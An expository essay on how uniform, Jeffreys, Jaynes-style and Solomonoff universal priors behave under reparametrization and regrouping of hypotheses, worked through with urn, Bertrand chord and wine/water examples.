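# Reparametrization invariance, indifference priors and Solomonoff's universal prior

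## Why a uniform prior depends on how the unknown is described

Bayesian statistics is a method of learning from data using probabilities. A person starts with a prior, the probabilities she gives to competing hypotheses before she sees the data. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start from. The oldest advice for someone with no relevant knowledge is to treat the hypotheses alike. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton quotes Keynes as saying that probabilities must be equal if "there is an absence of positive ground for assigning unequal ones". Keynes immediately warned that the rule, as it stood, could lead to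 contradictions.

The principle of indifference is easy to apply to finitely many hypotheses. If an urn holds either only black balls or only white ones, each possibility gets probability 1/2, and with N hypotheses each gets 1/N. If the urn instead holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, the chance θ of drawing a black ball can be any number from 0 to 1. Infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Statisticians therefore use a density, a function w(θ) for which the area under the curve over a range of values is the probability that θ lies in that range. Any single value then has probability zero. Indifference becomes the uniform density w(θ) = 1, under which the probability that θ lies between a and b is b − a. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that no uniform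 distribution adds up to 1 for an endless list of hypotheses or for a quantity that ranges over the whole number line.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what the uniform density implies for prediction. Suppose that n draws, with the ball put back each time, have produced k black balls. For a given θ, the probability of that exact sequence of colours is θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), and the average of this over all θ from 0 to 1 is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. For the same sequence with one more black ball at the end, the average is (k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!. The longer sequence's probability divided by the shorter one's is the probability that the next ball is black, and almost everything cancels:

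P(next ball is black) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before the first draw, moves towards the observed frequency as draws accumulate, and never reaches certainty. Laplace believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times since the creation, so he used the rule to put the probability of another sunrise at 1,826,214/1,826,215. He added that the figure holds only for someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises, a caveat that many of his critics overlooked.

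### Uniform in θ or uniform in √θ

Under the uniform density on θ, the probability before any draw that θ is at most 1/4 is 1/4. Suppose a second person describes the same urn by the square root of the chance, θ' = √θ. This number also runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds one-to-one with θ, so it is as good a label. If she knows nothing about θ, she knows nothing about θ' either, so by the principle of indifference she should make θ' uniform. Since θ is at most 1/4 exactly when θ' is at most 1/2, she gives the same event a probability of 1/2. She therefore considers the event twice as likely as the first person does, although both have the same evidence and follow the same principle.

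The square root comes up in ordinary science. A recessive trait appears in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant. If the variant makes up a fraction q of the gene copies in a randomly mating population, the trait appears in a fraction q² of the people. A geneticist who has no idea how common the variant is also has no idea how common the trait is, but she can't put a uniform prior on both q and q².

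The disagreement does not always disappear as data come in. If √θ is uniform, the calculation that led to Laplace's rule gives (k + 1/2)/(n + 3/2) for the probability of black on the next draw. Before any draws this is 1/3, compared with Laplace's 1/2. After ten black balls in ten draws the two formulas nearly agree, at 0.913 and 0.917. After ten white balls in ten draws they give 0.043 and 0.083, and this factor of about two persists however long the run of white balls grows. The choice of parameter therefore matters most for events that nobody has yet observed, which is when people most want to rely on a prior.

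To see exactly what happens to the density, take a narrow band of θ' values of width h. Because θ = θ'², the matching band of θ values has width of about 2θ'h. The two bands contain the same urns and so must carry the same probability. In general, a density w on θ becomes

w̃(θ') = w(θ) · |dθ/dθ'|

on the new label, where dθ/dθ' is the rate at which θ changes as θ' changes. A uniform density on θ therefore turns into 2θ' on the square root, which is zero at the left end and rises steadily to 2 at the right. Its area from 0 to 1/2 is 1/4, the first person's answer again. In the other direction, a uniform density on √θ turns into 1/(2√θ) on θ, which piles up near zero.

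The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, turns the failure into a test for any rule that produces priors. Suppose the rule gives a prior w for θ, and let θ' = f(θ) be a one-to-one relabelling. Applying the rule directly to θ' gives a prior w', while converting w by the formula above gives a prior w̃. The rule has reparametrization invariance if w' = w̃ for every such relabelling. The indifference principle fails when f is the square root, because w' is 1 and w̃ is 2θ'. It passes for relabellings that only shift, flip or rescale the range, such as giving the chance as a percentage, because these stretch every part of the range equally.

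The test challenges the justification for choosing a uniform density for θ, not uniform densities themselves. Someone who makes that choice, and transforms the density correctly when the unknown is described by √θ instead, never contradicts herself. But she has no reason to start from θ rather than √θ, because the principle of indifference is supposed to require only ignorance, and she is equally ignorant of both.

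### Chords of a circle, wine and water

Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case of this in 1889. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius 1, and a chord of the circle is picked at random. Bertrand gave three different answers for the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side.

- Pick two endpoints at random on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one endpoint; the chord is longer than the side if the other endpoint falls on the opposite arc, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
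- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies less than halfway out from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

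A chord's length depends only on its distance d from the centre, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side when d is below 1/2. The radius construction chooses a point along a radius, which makes d uniform and gives a probability of 1/2. The midpoint construction chooses a point in the disc, which makes d² uniform because area grows with the square of the distance, and gives 1/4. These are the same two answers that a uniform √θ and a uniform θ gave in the running example. The endpoint construction makes an angle uniform, and that angle is a third way to describe the same distance.

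Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is right or wrong, because the question is badly posed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later argued that the symmetries of the problem single out 1/2. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (Shackel, 2024) stays closer to Bertrand and proposes a more general principle about evidence that would limit where indifference applies.

In 2014 Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi tried to average the choice away. They averaged over every possible way of tossing a stick onto the circle and got the uniform answer, 1/2. Shackel objected that the same averaging works for any labelling of the chords and gives a different answer for each. Sassoli de Bianchi's reply, *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), concedes the mathematics and proves a general version of it. If cutting an interval into equal pieces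 and shuffling them leaves a probability distribution unchanged, the distribution must be uniform. Squeezing the left half of the interval into its left quarter and stretching the rest to fill the gap then gives the left quarter probability 1/2, whereas the uniform distribution gives it 1/4. So no distribution is unchanged by both operations, and anyone who applies indifference must get a notion of size from somewhere else.

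Sassoli de Bianchi thinks this matters little, because we can get the size from a description of the physical object. Throwing a stick, throwing two pebbles at the rim and throwing one pebble into the disc are different experiments with different answers. That seems right for chords, but I doubt it helps much with the urn or with any unknown chance in nature, because a person choosing a prior for θ usually has no description of the process that fixed θ.

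In Richard von Mises's wine and water puzzle, a glass holds a mixture in which the ratio of wine to water is somewhere between 1/3 and 3, and we want the probability that this ratio is at most 2. If the ratio is uniformly distributed, the probability is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. But we could equally well describe the mixture by the ratio of water to wine, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The same event is then that the ratio of water to wine is at least 1/2, and if that ratio is uniformly distributed, the probability is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

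Requiring a description that treats wine and water alike does not settle the answer, because more than one description does so. Wine's share of the mixture, which runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the logarithm of the ratio both treat the liquids alike, but a uniform prior on the share gives a probability of 5/6, while one on the logarithm gives about 0.82. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers several further solutions and concludes that a probability means nothing without a sample space, the set of possible outcomes to which the event belongs. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but we still have to choose the sample space, which was the original difficulty.

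On a stricter reading of the principle of indifference, ignorance alone does not imply a uniform density, contrary to what Laplace assumed. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, builds a formal logic in which indifference means that swapping names which the background assumptions treat identically must leave every probability unchanged. If those assumptions include only a number c between 0 and 1, the principle does not constrain how c is distributed. Adding a second number, defined as d = 1 − c, forces the distribution of c to be symmetric about 1/2. If d is instead defined by a formula that swaps the interval below 1/3 with the interval above it, the principle gives probability 1/2 to c being at most 1/3. Swanson explains that adding the definition changes the problem, because once both names are present, nothing marks which number was the original.

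### Merging and splitting hypotheses

A uniform prior can depend on the description for finite sets of hypotheses as well as for continuous quantities. Relabelling N hypotheses is harmless because each keeps probability 1/N, and Hutter notes that the indifference principle passes the reparametrization test in this case. But people can also disagree about what counts as one hypothesis, and *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that Bertrand's paradox therefore applies to finite cases. Norton's example is a pair of coins on display. Equal weight on "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" gives one head a probability of 1/3, while equal weight on the four arrangements of the two coins gives it 1/2.

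Rathmanner and Hutter give a much larger version, in which someone draws 1,000 balls from the urn, putting each one back. The number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 1,000, and equal weight on each count gives every count a probability of 1/1001. One could just as reasonably put equal weight on each of the 2^1000 possible sequences of black and white. Only one sequence has no black balls, while roughly 10^300 have exactly 500, so a count of 500 now has a probability of about 0.025, some 25 times as much as before. The probability that at most a quarter of the balls drawn are black falls from about 1/4 to less than one in 10^57.

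The two priors also lead to very different predictions. Suppose that the first ten draws are all black. A person who put equal weight on the counts, and on the possible orders within each count, follows Laplace's rule and expects black next with probability 11/12. A person who put equal weight on the sequences gives black a probability of 1/2, because half of the sequences that begin with ten black balls continue with black. Her probability would still be 1/2 after 999 black balls in a row. She can never learn anything from the draws because the prior she chose to express total ignorance about the sequence is the same as that of someone certain that half the balls in the urn are black.

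Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the urn under reparametrization, but going from sequences to counts is not a relabelling, since many sequences share one count. The example belongs under the broader requirement they call regrouping invariance. A rule meets this requirement if, for every way of merging or splitting hypotheses, applying it directly to the merged hypotheses gives the same probabilities as applying it to the finer ones and adding up the probabilities of those that merge. With densities, an integral replaces the sum. The urn shows that the indifference principle fails this requirement even with finitely many hypotheses.

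In the other example, an observer records only whether each raven is black and assigns a uniform prior to the share θ of black ravens. A more careful observer records whether each raven is black, white or coloured, and assigns a uniform prior to all triples of shares that add up to 1. For a given black share θ, the white share can be anything from 0 to 1 − θ, and the coloured share is whatever remains. Her density for the black share is therefore proportional to 1 − θ, and scaling it to a total of 1 gives 2(1 − θ).

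This density favours small proportions of black ravens. The probability that at most a quarter of ravens are black rises from 1/4 to 7/16, and the probability that the first raven is black falls from 1/2 to 1/3. These probabilities change before anyone has seen a raven, only because the observer uses more colour categories. With d categories, Laplace's rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + d), so an observer with 100 categories who has seen ten ravens, all black, expects the next to be black with probability 11/110 = 1/10. An observer who recorded the same ravens only as black or not black would assign a probability of 11/12.

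One natural reply is to apply indifference only to the finest division of the possibilities and add up those probabilities to get the coarser ones. This resolves some puzzles, such as Keynes's example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. Indifference between red and not red gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 each to black and blue, for a total of 3/2. But Norton objects that colours have no finest division, because any band of the spectrum splits into ever narrower bands. Choosing equal bands doesn't help, since equal bands of wavelength are unequal bands of frequency. The 1,000 draws do have a finest division, the set of sequences, but a person who is indifferent over those learns nothing from any number of black balls.

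## Jeffreys priors and symmetry arguments

A uniform density assumes a distance between hypotheses, and that distance changes if we label them by √θ instead of θ. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed basing the distance on the probabilities that each hypothesis implies for what we might observe. Two values of θ are then far apart if they imply noticeably different probabilities. These probabilities don't depend on how we label the hypotheses, so a prior based only on them shouldn't either.

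Jeffreys measured this distance with the Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. If p(x|θ) is the probability of data x when the parameter is θ, then

I(θ) = the average of (d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²,

where the average runs over all the data that could occur, weighted by their probabilities under θ. The derivative is the proportional change in the probability of x per unit change in θ. I(θ) is therefore large where a slight change in θ would alter the probabilities of the data a lot. Jeffreys' rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ).

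For a single draw from the urn, log p(x|θ) is log θ if the ball is black and log(1 − θ) if it is white. The derivatives are 1/θ and −1/(1 − θ). Squaring them and weighting them by θ and 1 − θ gives I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). A fixed number n of draws has n times this information, but n cancels when we scale the density to integrate to 1.

### Why the rule is invariant

*Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018) gives the short proof for one parameter. Let θ' be a smooth one-to-one relabelling of θ. By the chain rule, d log p/dθ' equals d log p/dθ times dθ/dθ'. The second factor does not depend on the data, so squaring and averaging give

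I'(θ') = I(θ) · (dθ/dθ')², and hence √I'(θ') = √I(θ) · |dθ/dθ'|.

This is how a density converts from θ to θ'. Applying Jeffreys' rule directly to θ' therefore gives the same prior as converting the prior for θ, as Hutter's test requires. With several parameters, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, and the square root of its determinant transforms in the same way.

In the running example, the area under 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) from 0 to 1 is π, so the Jeffreys prior for the chance of black is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The probability that θ is at most a is then (2/π) arcsin √a, which for a = 1/4 is (2/π)(π/6) = 1/3. A person who works with θ' = √θ finds the Fisher information 4/(1 − θ'²) and the prior 2/(π√(1 − θ'²)). The same event is now that θ' is at most 1/2, and its probability is (2/π) arcsin(1/2), again 1/3. The principle of indifference gave this event probability 1/4 when applied to θ and 1/2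 when applied to θ'.

They also make the same predictions. After k black balls in n draws, the probability of black on the next draw is (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). After ten black balls in ten draws, this is 10.5/11, or about 0.955, compared with 0.917 under Laplace's rule.

### Indifference over what the data can distinguish

The Jeffreys prior for the urn is lowest at θ = 1/2 and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. It has this shape because draws measure θ more precisely near 0 and 1, though it looks odd for someone who claims to know nothing about θ. After n draws, the observed frequency typically misses θ by about √(θ(1 − θ)/n). With 100 draws, that is 0.05 when θ is 1/2 and about 0.01 when θ is 0.01. A hundred draws can therefore separate 0.01 from 0.05 fairly well, but not 0.50 from 0.54.

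Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, explain that √I(θ) measures length in units of standard deviations, so a line of length L contains about L distinguishable parameter values. For 100 draws, the range from 0 to 1 has length 10π, or about 31. The part up to 1/4 has length 10.5, a third of the total, so its prior probability is 1/3. Jeffreys' rule spreads belief evenly over distinguishable distributions of the data, whereas Laplace spread it evenly over parameter values. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* derives the prior this way, by counting distributions as one when they are nearly indistinguishable given the data.

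A second route leads to the same formula. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed what he called reference priors, and Hutter presents the idea as a minimax problem, which means making the worst case as good as possible. Someone who predicts by averaging over a prior w will on average give the data a lower probability than someone who knows the true θ. After many draws, the expected shortfall in log probability is roughly

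½ ln(n/(2πe)) + ln(√I(θ)/w(θ)).

Only the last term depends on w. If w is proportional to √I(θ), that term is the same for every θ; for the urn it is ln π. Any other density also has area 1, so it must lie below this one somewhere, and the shortfall is larger there. Bernardo's and Jeffreys' priors often coincide, though Hutter adds that Bernardo's can depend on the class of models and the number of observations.

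The Jeffreys prior does not describe pure ignorance, because the rule for constructing it uses full knowledge of how the data depend on θ. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) suggests calling it the reparametrisation invariant prior instead of an uninformative one. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes a similar shift in Jeffreys' own view. In 1931 he held that a proposition has only one correct probability given a body of data, but by the 1950s he regarded priors as conventions that scientists might settle by international agreement, as they do units of measurement.

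### Infinite totals, stopping rules and many parameters

The area under √I(θ) is finite for the urn, but it is often infinite. If θ is the unknown centre of a bell curve of known width, the information is the same everywhere, so the density is constant over an infinite line. For an unknown standard deviation σ, the density is 1/σ, which gives equal weight to the ranges from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on without end. Statisticians call such priors improper. They give no probability, before the data arrive, that σ is at most 1, for example. Bayes' rule may still turn them into an ordinary distribution afterwards, but *The Bayesian Way* (2025) warns that one has to check this each time. Kass and Wasserman are less worried, because they think a badly behaved result usually signals that the problem itself is hard, and that a very spread-out prior with a finite total would probably run into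 similar trouble.

The dependence on the sampling plan is harder to excuse. Suppose one person decides to draw ten balls, and only the last is black. Another decides to draw until the first black ball, which also comes on the tenth draw. They have seen the same sequence, and its probability is θ(1 − θ)⁹ under either plan. But the expected number of draws under the second person's plan is 1/θ, and each draw has information 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so her total information is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)) and her Jeffreys density is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)).

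The first person puts the probability of black on the next draw at 1.5/11, or 0.136, and the second puts it at 1/10.5, or 0.095. The second person's prior is improper, with infinite area below 1/4, so it gives her no initial probability that θ is at most 1/4. The two priors differ because Fisher information averages over all the data that might have occurred, and the stopping rule determines what those are. Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the data that did occur. Someone who values Bayesian methods because they make the experimenter's intentions irrelevant loses that advantage by adopting Jeffreys' rule.

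Jeffreys rejected the results of his own general rule for problems with several parameters. Suppose that several groups of measurements have different unknown means but share one unknown standard deviation. With 30 observations in total, estimating ten means should leave less information about the standard deviation than estimating one, and hence more uncertainty about each mean. Kass and Wasserman point out that under the general rule, a given sample mean and pooled variance imply the same uncertainty in both cases. Jeffreys therefore treated the means separately from the other parameters, which restores the density 1/σ but requires the user to decide which parameters to separate. Clarke and Wasserman, in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, study the general conflict between a prior that is uninformative about one quantity of interest and a prior that is uninformative about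 all the parameters together.

Abbott and Machta show that Jeffreys' rule can do very badly in models with many parameters. They modelled a signal as a sum of exponential decays with unknown rates, measured at 26 times with fixed noise. With three decay rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 rates and the same data, it pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best-fitting curve.

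This happens because most directions in such a model's parameter space have a Fisher length far below 1, so no feasible experiment could detect movement along them. The determinant multiplies the lengths of all directions, including the undetectable ones. Nearly all the prior weight therefore falls where the undetectable directions are longest, which has nothing to do with the measurements.

Abbott and Machta instead choose the prior that maximises the information the planned experiment should yield about the parameters. This is close to Bernardo's idea but doesn't assume unlimited data. Their prior is also independent of the labelling, and adding irrelevant parameters barely changes its predictions. However, it usually puts all its weight on separate points and changes with the amount of data planned. It approaches the Jeffreys prior as the data grow, but the amount of data needed grows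 exponentially with the number of parameters. Kass and Wasserman had already called it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

### Two colours or three

Jeffreys' rule also lacks regrouping invariance. An observer who sorts ravens into black and not black gets a prior for the black share θ with mean 1/2. One who sorts them into black, white and coloured gets a prior in which each share has mean 1/3. The second observer's density for θ is 1/(2√θ), the same as if √θ had a uniform prior. Splitting "not black" into two categories therefore raises the probability that θ is at most 1/4 from 1/3 to 1/2, which is one of the two answers that Jeffreys' rule had seemed to reconcile. With 100 colours, an observer who has seen ten ravens, all black, gives the next one a probability of only 10.5/60 = 0.175 of being black.

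Hutter considers whether any prior of the same general kind avoids this. The uniform and Jeffreys priors for d categories both belong to the Dirichlet family, whose densities are proportional to the product of θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1) over the categories. After n observations, nₐ of them in category a, the probability that the next one falls in a is

(nₐ + αₐ)/(n + α₁ + … + α_d).

The numbers αᵢ therefore act like counts of imaginary earlier observations. The uniform prior sets every αᵢ to 1, and Jeffreys' rule sets every αᵢ to 1/2. Merging two categories adds their α's.

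Suppose we want to treat all categories alike, however many there are. With three categories, each gets the same parameter α, so merging white and coloured gives α for black and 2α for the rest. But if we start with two categories, black and the rest must have equal parameters. Both requirements can hold only if α = 0. The resulting prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is improper, and for two categories its density is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Under this prior, the predicted probability of each category equals its observed frequency nₐ/n. A single black raven therefore makes the observer certain that the next one will be black, which Hutter calls unacceptably overconfident.

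The statistician Walley (1996) gave up the single prior. He argued that inferences about the next marble from a bag shouldn't depend on how we list the possible colours, especially since we may not know what colours there are. His imprecise Dirichlet model uses every Dirichlet prior whose α's add up to a fixed number s, however they divide it among the colours. The lowest probability for colour a comes from priors that put almost all of s on other colours, and the highest from priors that put almost all of it on a:

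from nₐ/(n + s) to (nₐ + s)/(n + s).

Neither bound depends on the number of colours, so merging or splitting colours other than a has no effect. In Walley's example, one of six marbles drawn is red. For s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 0.125 and 0.375, a result Lee reproduces in the documentation of a software package for such methods.

Walley's model satisfies the invariance principle that single Dirichlet priors violate, but it gives less guidance. Before the first draw, the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1. The user must also choose s, which controls how fast the range narrows. With s = 2, after ten black ravens in ten sightings, the probability that the next raven is black ranges from 0.83 to 1.

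### Jaynes's transformation groups

Edwin Jaynes proposed a different solution, which keeps a single prior and looks for it in the symmetries of the problem. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973), he argued that indifference between events is unreliable because we pick the events by intuition. He proposed indifference between problems instead, meaning that we must assign the same probabilities in two problems if our state of knowledge is the same in both. Changing anything that a problem leaves unspecified must therefore leave its solution the same. Statisticians call a set of such changes a transformation group.

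Bertrand's chord problem does not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. Jaynes imagined long straws falling on a floor and required the distribution of the chords' midpoints to be invariant under rotation, scaling and translation.

- Rotation makes the density depend only on the distance r from the centre.
- Scaling compares a circle with a smaller one inside it. The probability that a midpoint lies within r of the centre must then be (r/R)^q for some positive q, where R is the radius. The chord is longer than the triangle's side with probability (1/2)^q, and the answer 1/3 drops out because the distribution behind it does not have this form.
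- Shifting compares two overlapping circles that the same straw crosses. The midpoint of the chord differs between the circles, and the probabilities match only if q = 1.

The answer is therefore 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that Jaynes's answer came from his choice to throw straws rather than from the symmetries he credited. Suppose we instead throw darts, each marking the midpoint of a chord. If we shift the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas with a straw the line stays and the midpoint changes. Requiring that the shift make no difference to the darts gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. Spinning a needle once to pick a point on the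 rim and again to pick a direction gives 1/3, since the two starting orientations are arbitrary and both angles must be uniform. Drory also ran an experiment that selected chords directly, by balancing a stick upright on the rim and letting it fall. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a share of 0.339.

Drory's objection succeeds against the claim that symmetry makes Bertrand's question well posed. Each experiment confirmed the answer for its own procedure, and the question doesn't name a procedure. *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem* (2018) likewise concludes that Jaynes answered a different question from Bertrand's. Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, argue that even finite sets of evenly spaced chords can give all three answers. Their construction for 1/4 contains a slip, because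 it puts the chords' midpoints on evenly spaced circles, which would give 1/2. Circles that divide the disc into rings of equal area do give 1/4.

Sassoli de Bianchi recently defended Jaynes's answer by pointing out that, apart from a constant factor, only one way of measuring sets of straight lines in a plane is unchanged by every rotation and shift, and it gives 1/2. So 1/2 is not an arbitrary answer for thrown sticks. The defence is limited, though, because thrown pebbles have symmetries of their own. As Drory argued, the procedure still has to be specified before symmetry is applied.

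An unknown chance or mixture can have too many symmetries rather than too few. Jaynes admitted that he could not apply his method unambiguously to the wine and water puzzle, and suggested that no solution could satisfy all its symmetries. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) proves a similar result for a number x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. Relabelling x as 1 − x leaves the description of the problem unchanged, so x must be as likely to be below 1/2 as above it. Relabelling x as 1 − √(2x − x²) also leaves the description unchanged, and both relabellings undo themselves when applied twice. The second takes 1/2 to about 0.134 and reverses the order, so x must be as likely to be below 1/2 as above 0.134. Together, these conditions leave no probability between 0.134 and 1/2. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the probability everywhere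 else.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Jeffreys' rule avoids the contradiction because it requires a formula for the probability of the data as well as a range of possible values. If x is the chance of drawing a black ball, relabelling it as 1 − x only swaps the colours, but the other relabelling changes the formula for the probability of the draws. The two descriptions then differ, so the rule does not have to give them the same density.

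## How Hutter derives invariance for the universal prior

Uniform and Jeffreys priors both change when an observer splits "not black" into white and coloured, and Rathmanner and Hutter report that no acceptable density stays the same under every regrouping. Their alternative gives each hypothesis its own weight instead of using a density, and hypotheses specified by shorter computer programs get larger weights. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published a theory of inductive inference in 1964.

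### Programs as descriptions

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can run a coded version of any other machine. We pick one as the reference machine and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x.

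A thousand 9s have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a thousand random digits typically have high complexity because even the shortest program has to contain more or less all of them. The phrase "a random thousand digit number" is short, but Rathmanner and Hutter don't count it as a description because it fits many numbers.

No program can compute K for every x. We can run all programs side by side and record the shortest one that has output x so far, but a shorter one may still be running, and we have no general way to tell whether it will stop. The recorded length decreases to K, but we may never know that it has reached K.

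Hutter uses programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), and two different programs can't both come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. If we count only the shortest program for each x, the total is smaller still. The numbers 2^(−K(x)) can therefore serve as prior weights, and the universal prior is

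w(hypothesis) = 2^(−K(hypothesis)).

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weights usually sum to less than 1, but we can rescale them if we want ordinary probabilities.

Hutter motivates this choice with two maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the observations, so every hypothesis that a program can specify gets a positive weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The rule also works for an infinite list of hypotheses, where no uniform distribution exists. A program can specify the whole number n in roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so the weight of n never falls much below 1/(n(log₂ n)²). Most numbers have a weight of at most 1/n, but numbers that a short program can specify, such as 2^1000, have far more.

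Indifference also leads to nearly the same weights. If all long strings of random bits are equally likely programs, the probability that the machine outputs x is the sum of 2^(−L) over every program for x, not just the shortest. As Banerjee (2026) explains in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, this sum equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, because an object with many programs must also have a short one. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, since the preference for simple hypotheses follows from treating all programs alike. But the argument requires choosing a programming language first, much as indifference over θ required choosing a parameter.

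### Weights on single values of θ

Hutter gives the weight 2^(−K(θ)) to each computable value of θ, the unknown chance of drawing a black ball, and zero to all other values. A number is computable if some program can approximate it as closely as we like. Fractions are computable, and so are √(1/2) and 1/π. But every program is a finite string of bits, so the computable numbers can be arranged in an infinite list, and most real numbers are not on it.

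We couldn't give every real number a positive weight anyway. At most ten values can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so the values with positive weight can always be listed.

Converting such weights to a new parameter requires no derivative. The urn with θ = 1/4 is the urn with √θ = 1/2, so it has the same weight under either label. A density needs the factor |dθ/dθ'| because changing the parameter stretches some intervals and squeezes others, which doesn't affect the weight of a single point.

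The prior gives zero weight to uncomputable values, and the true θ might be one of them. But every interval contains computable values, so some are as close to the true θ as we like. Hutter considers mixing in a uniform density to cover the uncomputable values, and decides that this is unnecessary because Solomonoff's full predictor averages over all computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences, not only over urns with a fixed θ. Laplace's rule is one of these ways, so whatever the true θ, the full predictor's expected shortfall in log probability exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, however many balls we draw.

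### The proof for one-to-one relabellings

In sections 6.3 to 6.5 of their treatise, Rathmanner and Hutter state that the universal prior "approximately satisfies" reparametrization and regrouping invariance, which they say is possible because the prior is not a density. They don't prove this but refer the reader to Hutter's 2007 paper, which contains the derivations and a comparison with Jeffreys. An earlier conference version, Hutter (2006), *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, has the same arguments but omits the proof of the lemma used for regrouping invariance.

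I don't think the remark about densities explains much. Equal weights on the 1,001 possible counts of black balls are not a density either, and they still disagree with equal weights on the sequences. Point weights make it trivial to convert a prior from one label to another. But invariance also requires that applying the rule afresh to the new labels gives the same weights, and Hutter needs the properties of K to show this.

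Let θ' = f(θ) be a one-to-one relabelling. One person gives an urn the weight 2^(−K(θ)), and another, who works with the new label, gives the same urn 2^(−K(θ')). To compare them, take the shortest program for θ and combine it with a program for f and a short instruction to apply the second to the output of the first. The combined program outputs θ', so

K(θ') ≤ K(θ) + K(f) + c,

where c is the length of the instruction. The same construction works in reverse with a program for the inverse of f. If f is the square root, its inverse is squaring, which also has a short program. For labels that are finite strings, we can always turn a program for f into one for its inverse by adding a search that tries possible labels until f gives the right result.

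The two complexities therefore differ by at most about K(f) bits, and the two weights by a factor of at most about 2^K(f). The weights are "equal up to a constant factor" because this bound depends on the relabelling but not on the urn. The indifference principle does not satisfy even this weaker form of invariance. For the square root, its two densities are 1 and 2θ', and their ratio grows without limit as θ' approaches zero.

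Hutter grants that Jeffreys' rule satisfies the same invariance requirement exactly. But the argument for the universal prior doesn't use the probabilities that hypotheses assign to the data, so it applies to any class of hypotheses that programs can specify, not only to independent draws from an urn. For the same reason, the weight 2^(−K(θ)), unlike the Jeffreys prior, doesn't depend on the experimenter's stopping rule.

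### A code that can square

We can see what the proof relies on by using a much simpler code than the reference machine's. The Elias gamma code writes a whole number in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 00101, and a reader can count the leading zeros to work out where the number ends. We can describe a fraction by the codes for its numerator and denominator, and give it the weight 2^(−length).

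The fraction 1/1024 then takes 22 bits, 1 for the numerator and 21 for the denominator. Its square, 1/1,048,576, takes 42 bits. If an urn's θ is this square, so that √θ is 1/1024, a person who describes the urn by √θ gives it 2^20 (about a million) times as much weight as one who describes it by θ. For 1/2 and its square 1/4, the factor is only 4. The factor grows without limit as the fractions get smaller, so this rule isn't invariant even up to a constant factor, although it uses point weights.

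We can add one more bit to the front of each description. A 0 means the fraction follows as before, and a 1 means "square what follows". The square of 1/1024 then takes 23 bits (the new bit plus the 22 bits for 1/1024) instead of 42.

Allowing the instruction only once doesn't quite solve the problem. Since 1/1024 is the square of 1/32, it now takes only 13 bits, and its square still takes 10 more. So we have to let the code repeat the instruction, with a 0 to mark where the fraction starts. Then 1/1024 takes 14 bits and its square takes 15. The square of any fraction now takes at least as many bits as the fraction and at most one more, so the two weights always agree within a factor of 2.

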